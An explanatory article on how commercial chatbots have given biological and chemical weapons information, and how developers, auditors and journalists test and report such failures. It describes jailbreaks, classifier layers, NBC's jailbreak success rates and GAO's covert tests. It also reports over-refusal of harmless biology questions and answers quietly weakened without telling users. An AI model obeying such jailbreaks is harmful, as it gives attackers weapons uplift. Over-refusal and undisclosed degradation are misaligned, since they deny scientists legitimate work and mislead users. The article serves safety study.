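# Dangerous Biological and Classified Information in Commercial Chatbots, and How Developers Respond to Reports

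## What chatbots are asked for and what counts as a failure

Commercial chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. The companies behind the best-known ones, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), try to make them refuse help with biological weapons, but scientists, journalists and ordinary users have obtained answers about acquiring dangerous biological material, producing a weapon from it and releasing it. The developers seldom deny that their products gave these answers, but they dispute that the answers would let anyone cause harm.

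In 2026 several scientists showed the New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations that alarmed them, for an article that The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from giving people "what they'd need to act". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied some of the chats, thinks the industry should restrict far more biological information to approved users. An answer can break a developer's rule and still be of no use to an attacker, so both sides can be right about the same transcript.

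### What people ask

People ask chatbots about biology for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's most capable models, gives the examples of interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Professional researchers ask about virology, toxicology and molecule design. Some people ask about using pathogens and poisons as weapons. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, found that users had made such requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

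Developers cannot tell a researcher from an attacker by the topic of a request. Much of biology is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it can serve both legitimate research and harm. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Developers try to prevent dangerous answers partly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and partly with a safety classifier, a separate model that reads a request or an answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Either can cause over-refusal, where the product declines a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one.

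Companies have set different limits on what their chatbots will answer. OpenAI refuses requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable a biological weapon, and answers dual-use questions at a high level without actionable steps. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it loosened the classifier, which then blocked biology requests about 85% less often in the company's own tests. A reply about a patient's lab results could therefore have counted as a failure in June but not in August.

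### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments over a transcript usually run together four questions:

- Did the chatbot answer a request that its developer meant it to refuse?
- Was the answer correct?
- Would it help someone who could not otherwise succeed?
- Did the developer repair the failure once told of it?

These tests can give different results. Suppose a bakery instructs its website chatbot never to give out its ginger biscuit recipe, but a customer gets the whole recipe by wording the question cleverly. The chatbot fails the first test because the bakery wanted a refusal. It passes the third because the bakery also prints the recipe on every tin, so the customer can't bake anything they couldn't bake before. Now suppose the chatbot refuses to reveal the recipe for a secret cake but helps the customer fix each failed attempt to copy it. It passes the first test by keeping to the letter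 of the rule, but fails the third because the customer can now make the cake. Developers worry about this kind of help. OpenAI, for example, lists laboratory troubleshooting, along with step-by-step instructions, as guidance that can be risky in the wrong hands.

These questions are easily confused. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in an incident monitor run by the intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies the scientists' transcripts as an "incident" rather than a "hazard". Its reasoning, which is machine-generated and does not represent the OECD's views, infers from the chatbots' answers that harm had occurred or come closer, citing one arrest as the link.

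**Whether the chatbot answered** is harder to settle when a jailbreak is involved, meaning any input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards are meant to block. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns computer security, helps explain how such a dispute can arise. It describes classifiers that deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak reaches only that margin, a narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, but it was assessing its own product.

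Developers and auditors may also count failures differently. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested the four main chatbots on attacks with explosives and attacks on the electrical grid, but not on biology. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each product at some point refused, removed material or suspended an account, but eventually supplied usable information. One developer reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and told the auditors that a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," Kevin Walsh of GAO said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The developer was measuring how often its safeguards held, while the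 auditors wanted to know whether a persistent person would get through, and one success may be enough for someone planning an attack.

**Whether the answer was correct** is hard to establish because nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon recipe by following it. Instead, experts judge the answer by reading it. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that some experts who read ChatGPT conversations for the Wall Street Journal found certain replies accurate and simple enough for a person with high-school biology. Researchers sometimes use software instead of experts, which gives weaker evidence. MinoHealth AI Labs, a company in Ghana, removed the safeguards from its own drug-discovery model and had it design 1,020 proteins and 5,000 small molecules that a prediction program rated as probably toxic. The researchers made none of them, according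 to Infobae's *Laboratorio de Ghana hizo que su IA diseñara más de 6.000 posibles* (2026), so nobody knows how many would actually be poisonous.

A chatbot's answer can contain errors and still help someone do harm. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans GAO obtained from chatbots included a date with no scheduled event, some inaccurate maps and some overlooked physical barriers, but the auditors still called them "largely viable". One scientist who got a long answer about producing a virus from a Google product told the Times that it was not entirely accurate but could still help someone with bad intentions a good deal. How much an error protects the public depends on whether the reader can spot it, since an expert may quickly correct a mistake that would delay a beginner by a month.

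**Uplift** is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a chatbot than with other sources such as the internet. A transcript alone can't show this, because it doesn't record how the person would have done without the chatbot. Anthropic made this objection to GAO, whose investigators had not tried the same tasks without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. In its public summary, GAO nevertheless said that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". GAO recorded the hours in its own tests, but the "weeks or months" are a judgement, perhaps a sound one, that nobody in the investigation tested.

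Because uplift depends on what else is available, the same answer can matter less over time. In an example from Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. The jailbreak rates as serious if this happens in December 2021, before any other tool can find the flaw, but rates zero today, when every scanner detects it. Anthropic also considers how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero regardless of these factors. The industry has no agreed scale, and this one covers only computer security.

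The risk also depends on who is asking. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed the transcripts for the Times, thought that their logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. That is a different risk from helping a novice start from zero, and only trials with people can measure either one. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI holds that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained questions, so it looks for prolonged patterns of misuse in addition to blocking individual requests. If that is right, a single answer, whether bad or reassuring, is weak evidence of how dangerous a chatbot is.

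The developers' replies about particular chats may sound broader than they are. Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable 5, without its safeguards, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking so much biology. An answer that provides little uplift can therefore still matter if the method used to get it also works on more dangerous requests. A bakery loses nothing when its chatbot repeats a recipe from the tin, but the owner needs to know if the same wording would also extract the bakery's bank details. A single transcript rarely shows how far a method carries over to other requests.

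Checking **whether the developer repaired the failure** requires a new test after the repair, preferably by someone other than the developer. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses in GAO's test, re-ran them on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of that result. All four companies told the auditors that their products had improved since the spring, which may well be true but doesn't establish that the particular weakness is gone.

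### Which model gave the answer

"ChatGPT answered" or "Claude refused" is often too imprecise, because one product may run several models. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5 launched with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and users see a notice when this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that a different restriction on Fable 5, outside biology and cybersecurity, weakened answers without notifying users. A tester who gets a poor answer therefore cannot always tell whether the model was incapable or restricted.

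Information blocked in a new model can still be available through an older one. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse questions about a specific threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with a previous version, which gave a detailed answer. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Someone who tested only the new model would have concluded that the repair worked.

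A model's safeguards can depend on how customers reach it, which version they get and what type of account they have. An app is a finished product that includes any filters and account rules the developer has added to the model. A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to a model directly, and its safeguards may differ from the app's. Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted partners. SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates Grok according to account type, and that paid American accounts like the ones GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones.

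An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and alter, so its developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. The download does not include a safety classifier that runs on the developer's servers, and the new owner can train the model to stop refusing requests. MinoHealth's founder said that a few days were enough to get the company's own model to ignore its safeguards. The developer of a commercial chatbot can say whether a failure has been fixed, but for a downloaded copy only whoever holds it can.

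### Hazardous information and classified information

Most of the biological information in these disputes is hazardous but publicly available in journals, textbooks and online protocols, and publishing it is generally legal. Information is classified when a government has legally restricted who may see it, whether or not it would help an attacker. Leaking a classified staffing table, for example, may be a crime even if the table is useless to a terrorist. Google said that the Gemini chats shown to the Times contained publicly available information. That is relevant to uplift, meaning how much the chats would help an attacker, but it is only a partial answer because gathering and ordering scattered facts is also a kind of help.

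Public facts can also reveal sensitive or classified information when combined. GAO has told Congress that this can happen with the digital traces defence personnel leave. US law goes further for nuclear weapons, treating Restricted Data as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

### Who reports failures

Security teams use "reporter" to mean anyone who tells a developer about a failure. Some reporters work at the developer's invitation. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was red-teaming an unreleased chatbot, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, when it gave him the answers he later described to the Times. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product. Security researchers can also apply to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* accepted vetted applicants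 who agreed to keep their findings secret, and offered $25,000 for one universal jailbreak that got all five of its biology questions answered. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the sum and made the programme permanent.

Others choose their own tests. Journalists at the Times tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, and the security firm Mindgard said it needed a day to break the safeguards of Kimi, a Chinese model. People who report failures from such tests may follow coordinated disclosure, telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time for repair, but nothing obliges them to. Some government bodies test with the companies' cooperation, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Fable 5's safeguards, and others test without the companies' knowledge, as GAO did. Rival firms occasionally run tests too. Researchers at Amazon, which is also an Anthropic partner,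 found the bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that led the US government to impose export controls on the model that June.

Ordinary users can also report a bad answer, but they appear in published accounts mostly as the people who asked the questions, when a company or newspaper describes their conversations.

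## How refusals work and why they fail

A commercial chatbot's refusal to answer a question about biological weapons may come from the model itself or from a separate system around it. Developers combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

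### One request through the layers

Suppose a pharmacologist asks Fable 5 for help isolating the substance in a snake's venom that lowers blood pressure. The request sounds dangerous, but Anthropic points out that captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from this kind of research.

A safety classifier checks the request before the model answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Fable 5's classifiers flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, advanced AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic makes the biology classifier by writing rules for what to allow and block, preparing training data that follows those rules, and training a small AI system on that data. The classifiers also check for harmful output, because an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous answer. In August 2026 Anthropic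 still treated toxicology as dual-use, so the classifier would probably block the pharmacologist's request.

The pharmacologist would still get a reply, because Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to the less capable Opus 5. This protects the public less if the two models are close in ability, and they may be. Anthropic's late-2026 product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, a later model than Opus 5, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The test is only a rough guide, since designing such proteins is ordinary drug research, but it suggests that rerouting works best when the weaker model has good safeguards of its own.

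If the classifier lets a request through, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the model learns biology from that text. The developer then trains it further on requests paired with good replies, and the good reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. This further training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make refusals more likely after similar requests. It does not produce a list of forbidden subjects that an engineer could inspect or correct.

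The company can also examine conversations afterwards. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For organisations that won't allow this, it is preparing a system that automatically monitors data in the customer's own infrastructure. Monitoring can connect requests that looked harmless individually, and the company can then ban the account. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* says that Anthropic flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. The Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* is more cautious, saying that Anthropic found cases where its systems "could have been used" towards such weapons, and that the claim met some scepticism.

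Outsiders know about these layers mainly from the developers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet its own standard. The public version leaves out proprietary details and anything that might help an attacker, which is reasonable but keeps readers from checking the whole argument. Anthropic adopted this standard for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

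### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Refusal training uses a finite number of examples, so it cannot cover every way of phrasing a dangerous request. Developers hope the model will generalise from these examples to all dangerous requests. It may instead learn to refuse based on a feature the dangerous examples happened to share, such as vocabulary or subject.

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found signs of this in five small models that anyone can download. DeLeeuw gave each model the same 75 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to questions close to real hazards. One model refused 65 of them when the text had its usual layout and none when the layout changed. Two others refused more than four-fifths of the harmless questions. In one family of models, DeLeeuw also found that internal features associated with refusal were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model went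 on to answer. He suggests these features may detect biology rather than danger.

Another test used questions about growing mushrooms that contain psilocybin, a hallucinogen that is illegal under US federal law but not toxic. One model refused between a quarter and a half of these questions, but it hedged on the most hazardous group of questions and refused none of them outright. The model may have learned to refuse what is illegal or notorious, which overlaps only partly with what could kill many people. DeLeeuw built the project over a hackathon weekend and calls the evidence preliminary. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and a commercial app controls the layout of the text. The exact failures may therefore not occur in commercial chatbots, but they show how a model can refuse many dangerous requests for the wrong reason.

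Better examples would not solve the problem of intent, since a researcher and an attacker can send the same words. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit this by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It cites the 2026 threat assessment by the US intelligence community, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. People working for such a programme would know how a real research question sounds. A human expert reading only the transcript might also be fooled.

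Refusals may also weaken over a long conversation. A chatbot generates each reply from everything said so far, and a long conversation may look little like the examples in its refusal training. A user can also spread a dangerous request across the conversation, so that no single question calls for a refusal but the answers together amount to a plan. Testing a chatbot with one question at a time would miss both problems.

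The last gap is that refusal training changes what the model tends to write but leaves most of what it learned from biology papers in place. DeLeeuw cites Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety training often affects only the first few words of an answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar conclusion by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and that a little more training can revive what the wrapper hid. A jailbreak therefore only has to produce a situation in which the learned refusal doesn't occur, because the model already has the knowledge.

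### How small failure rates add up

A safeguard that nearly always works can still fail against a persistent person. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 1% of dangerous requests, someone who asks once has a 99% chance of getting nothing. If the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting nothing from 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer.

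In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 300 give about 95%. If the developer improves the safeguard enough to cut p to 0.1%, a person needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63% again.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a chatbot always answers one of 100 dangerous questions and never answers the other 99. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but somebody who picks a question at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives. The estimate can be too low because people learn from refusals. Each refusal may show them where the limits are, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Once somebody finds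 a method that works, they can reuse it or publish it, and the next person starts with a much higher p.

Bans reduce n, the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, n falls from 100 to ten and the chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%. But someone who can open ten accounts still gets 100 attempts. Bans therefore work best where new accounts are hard to get, for example because the company checks identities.

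A single forbidden answer is also rarely enough to build anything. Suppose a project needs answers to five dangerous questions, and a person has an independent 63% chance of eventually getting each one. The chance of getting all five is 0.63^5, or about 10%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because one method gets all five answers. That helps explain why OpenAI's bounty pays for a single jailbreak that works on all its test questions.

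### The cost to innocent users

Blocking more questions would stop mostly innocent people, even with an accurate filter, because dangerous questions are rare. If users ask 10 million biology questions and 100 are harmful, a filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99,999 innocent questions. That is about 1,050 innocent questions for each harmful one it catches, and five harmful questions still get through.

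These figures are invented, but any large service with few attackers among its users has the same problem. If the developer cuts the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1%, the filter still stops about 105 innocent questions for each harmful one. To lower that to one innocent question for each harmful one, the filter would have to wrongly block only about one in 105,000 innocent questions.

A block is therefore weak evidence about the person who triggered it. The company could not sensibly ban everybody whose question the filter stopped, and its staff would struggle to read all 100,000 conversations. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model inconveniences innocent users less than a flat refusal would, which makes a broad filter easier to tolerate. Anthropic also said it started with a very broad filter on Fable 5 because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or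 months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology.

Counting blocks per account partly helps. In the same example, someone who asks ten innocent questions has roughly a 10% chance of being blocked once and almost no chance of being blocked five times, while someone who asks ten harmful questions will almost certainly be blocked at least five times. But this calculation again assumes that the filter's errors are independent, and for some users they aren't. A virologist's questions routinely resemble an attacker's, so counting blocks flags virologists along with attackers.

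### Vetted access for scientists

Developers can reduce this problem by checking the person as well as the question. Anthropic, for example, reserves the Mythos form of its top model for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the public form, Fable, has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other risky fields.

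Biologists had to wait longer than computer security specialists for this access. Anthropic said the first partners to get Mythos 5, in June 2026, were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In late August it said that biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to its Opus models for now. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had only begun to enrol participants. By late November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology.

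The two forms differ only slightly for most scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. These averages don't show how much the effect varies by field. A physicist may never trigger the safeguards, but Fable may refuse to help a toxicologist with the main part of the job.

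Vetting also lets the developer loosen the filter for people it has checked and keep it strict for everyone else. In the earlier example, moving professional biologists into a separate programme would remove many of the innocent questions that most resemble harmful ones, so a stricter public filter would do less damage to research.

But a scientific job does not prove good intentions. If Engadget's report is right, the people Anthropic stopped were scientists, and someone could also steal a vetted scientist's account. The developer therefore still has to monitor approved users, who lose some privacy in exchange for access. Vetting can also shut out people with legitimate work but few credentials, such as students, independent researchers and staff at small companies. The number shut out depends on what proof the developer demands and how quickly it decides.

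### Removing hazardous text before training

All these measures are meant to control a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer could instead remove hazardous text from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues say that people could consistently undo earlier protections against such tampering within a few hundred steps of further training.

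*Deep Ignorance* tested the alternative. Researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI laboratory), the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, with the same design and amount of training but different filtering of the text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

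The filter had two stages. The researchers first used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents that an earlier project had collected as examples of potentially hazardous knowledge. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier checked whether it was actually about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two terms and needed no further check, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the main training text, which inevitably included some harmless biology.

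To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves, so the results measure a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can also beat chance easily without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

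Filtering worked well on both versions. On the second, the filtered models scored about as low as random guessing would, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On the multiple-choice version, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material.

Filtering had a larger advantage when the researchers tampered with the models. The filtered models resisted relearning the missing biology through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models did not change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its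 own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but could not restore filtered knowledge that way. Filtering was not the best defense against every attack, however. When the researchers interfered directly with the models' internal activity, the filtered models held up surprisingly badly on the multiple-choice questions.

The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping to make the model confidently wrong. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

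These were small models with modest knowledge. The researchers stopped trying to make them more capable once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original test, barely more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. The experiment cannot rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter leaves in. A multiple-choice test also does not measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

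Some companies already filter their training data. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model, reusing filters it had made for GPT-4o, one of its commercial models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned such filtering had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI and worked on the study, told Goldman that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about it.

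Web search can restore much of the knowledge that filtering removes. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. The researchers supplied the right passage each time, so this did not test live searching, but it shows that a filtered model can use hazardous text once a search finds it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at answering from the abstract. No combination of defences held when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the text.

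O'Brien and colleagues argue that a chatbot with web search would probably add little in such cases, since the person could run the same search. That is reasonable for a fact on a single page, but less so when a beginner needs help understanding and combining several sources. The researchers also see a use for the same weakness. A company that runs its own model could train it without the hazardous text and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted scientist is using it.

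## What journalists and hired experts found by asking

The simplest way to test a chatbot's safeguards is to ask it forbidden questions. OpenAI had outside experts do this before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and journalists and scientists have since run their own tests. They have repeatedly obtained answers that the developers meant to block. It is much harder to tell from these tests how often that happens, or whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

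### The first tests, in 2023

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks and asked them to look for its worst uses. One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, described her testing to Gaulkin (2023) in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. She spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a "non-safety" version, to find out whether it was much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. But Kahn was testing for disinformation, hacking and sabotage of military data, so her opinion is weak evidence about biological risks.

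OpenAI summarised the experts' findings in GPT-4's system card, a document published with the model to describe its abilities and risks. The experts thought the main danger was that GPT-4 could shorten research by finding public but obscure information and explaining it to a non-expert. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials. OpenAI added that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks agreed, and told Gaulkin that GPT-4 didn't seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquisition. Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with other ways of searching, so the time saved was the experts' impression.

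In 2023, the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The Star reports that ChatGPT gave accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. Esvelt bought the materials and put them, unassembled, into test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks.

The colleague was almost certainly Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how he entered the White House grounds with a dozen test tubes in a small black box, after getting the recipe from a chatbot. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023 and reports that it alarmed officials. Casagrande also warned them that AI would soon be able to design entirely new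 pathogens, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026).

The box showed that a scientist could complete the acquisition stage with ChatGPT's help. Nobody assembled the pathogen, so the demonstration did not test the later stages. Esvelt could probably have drawn up the shopping list without a chatbot, and he knew enough to tell whether the instructions were right, while a beginner would have had to trust them.

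### One jailbreak on five OpenAI models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) is the only report of a major press test to include success rates. NBC's journalists used a single jailbreak, a short text that any user could send, while asking several OpenAI models about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They obtained hundreds of forbidden answers.

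| Model | How people could use it at the time | Tries | Forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | In ChatGPT, as an older option | Not published | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | In ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit | Not published | 49% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | As free downloads | 250 | 243 (97.2%) |
| GPT-5 | In ChatGPT, as the main model | 20 | 0 |

The figure for the two open-weight models comes from 250 tries, so if the questions were a fair sample, the true rate probably lies between 94% and 99%. NBC did not publish a separate rate for the biology questions, which the models may have answered more or less often than the rest.

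GPT-5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because 20 tries are too few to detect an occasional failure. Suppose GPT-5 really gives a forbidden answer with probability p each time. The chance of 20 refusals in a row is then (1 − p)^20. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce NBC's result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

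A model that fails 14% of the time would therefore pass NBC's test about one time in 20, which makes 14% the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate. At that rate, somebody who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. The true rate may well be zero, but NBC would have needed 299 refusals in a row to bring the bound below 1%.

The 20 tries show that GPT-5 resisted this jailbreak better than GPT-5-mini did. A model that failed 49% of the time would have about one chance in 700,000 of refusing 20 times in a row. These calculations assume that the tries were independent. A different jailbreak might have worked on GPT-5.

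Free users got only ten GPT-5 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini. ChatGPT's failure rate therefore depended on how long someone had used it that day, and NBC's rates for single models can't be averaged into one figure for the product.

NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined to explain how to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. NBC did not publish how many questions it asked them. A jailbreak that works on one company's models may fail on another's for reasons that have little to do with overall safety. Within six months, other testers had published answers that Grok, Gemini and Claude were supposed to withhold.

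Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC. Many of the individual steps looked correct to her, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. She also pointed out that scientific papers publish their methods so others can repeat the work, and anyone can find these papers with a search engine.

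NBC sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities that August. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates OpenAI's usage policies, that the company constantly refines its models, and that it runs such challenges to make its chatbots harder to break. In NBC's account, the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI had fixed this weakness. NBC's journalists believed the jailbreak still worked on several of the models at the time of publication. OpenAI had earlier said o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release, so either the programme did not include this kind of jailbreak or OpenAI accepted the risk.

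### Grok and the CivAI demonstration

In January 2026, journalists at LBC, a British radio broadcaster, got Grok to explain how to make several chemical weapons and a toxin, and to give information about producing one biological weapon. Henrys reports in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that this took less than five minutes. Grok at first cited biosecurity rules and tried to move the conversation to safer topics, but the journalists easily got past this.

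They then tried to get the same results from other chatbots. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave no details that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and Claude ended the conversation, according to LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*. Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws for the government, attributed the difference to the companies' instructions to their chatbots. He said that Grok was instructed to refuse when a user clearly intended to build a weapon, while Claude was instructed not to give any information that could be used for one. If he is right, Grok's developer chose a narrower rule, and some of Grok's answers may have followed it.

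The specialists LBC consulted disagreed about how much the answers mattered. Lennie Phillips, who investigated chemical attacks in Syria for the international chemical weapons watchdog, thought they would widen the pool of people able to make such weapons. He also worried that Grok had described what gets people caught. James Milnes, a former NATO specialist, said that most of the knowledge had been public for years and that AI "does not replace real capability". Alexander Ghionis of the University of Sussex suggested that a fluent answer can make a weapon seem feasible much sooner than it is. That could tempt more people to try, even if nearly all fail. LBC's experts also said that someone who followed Grok's instructions for the toxin might poison themselves.

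The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and raised them with xAI, as SpaceXAI was then known. The company's only reply to LBC before publication was an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, opened an investigation and spoke directly to the researcher Peter Garraghan after he reported that its model would help plan attacks, according to *Разследват китайски AI модел*, a Bulgarian article based on a Fox News report.

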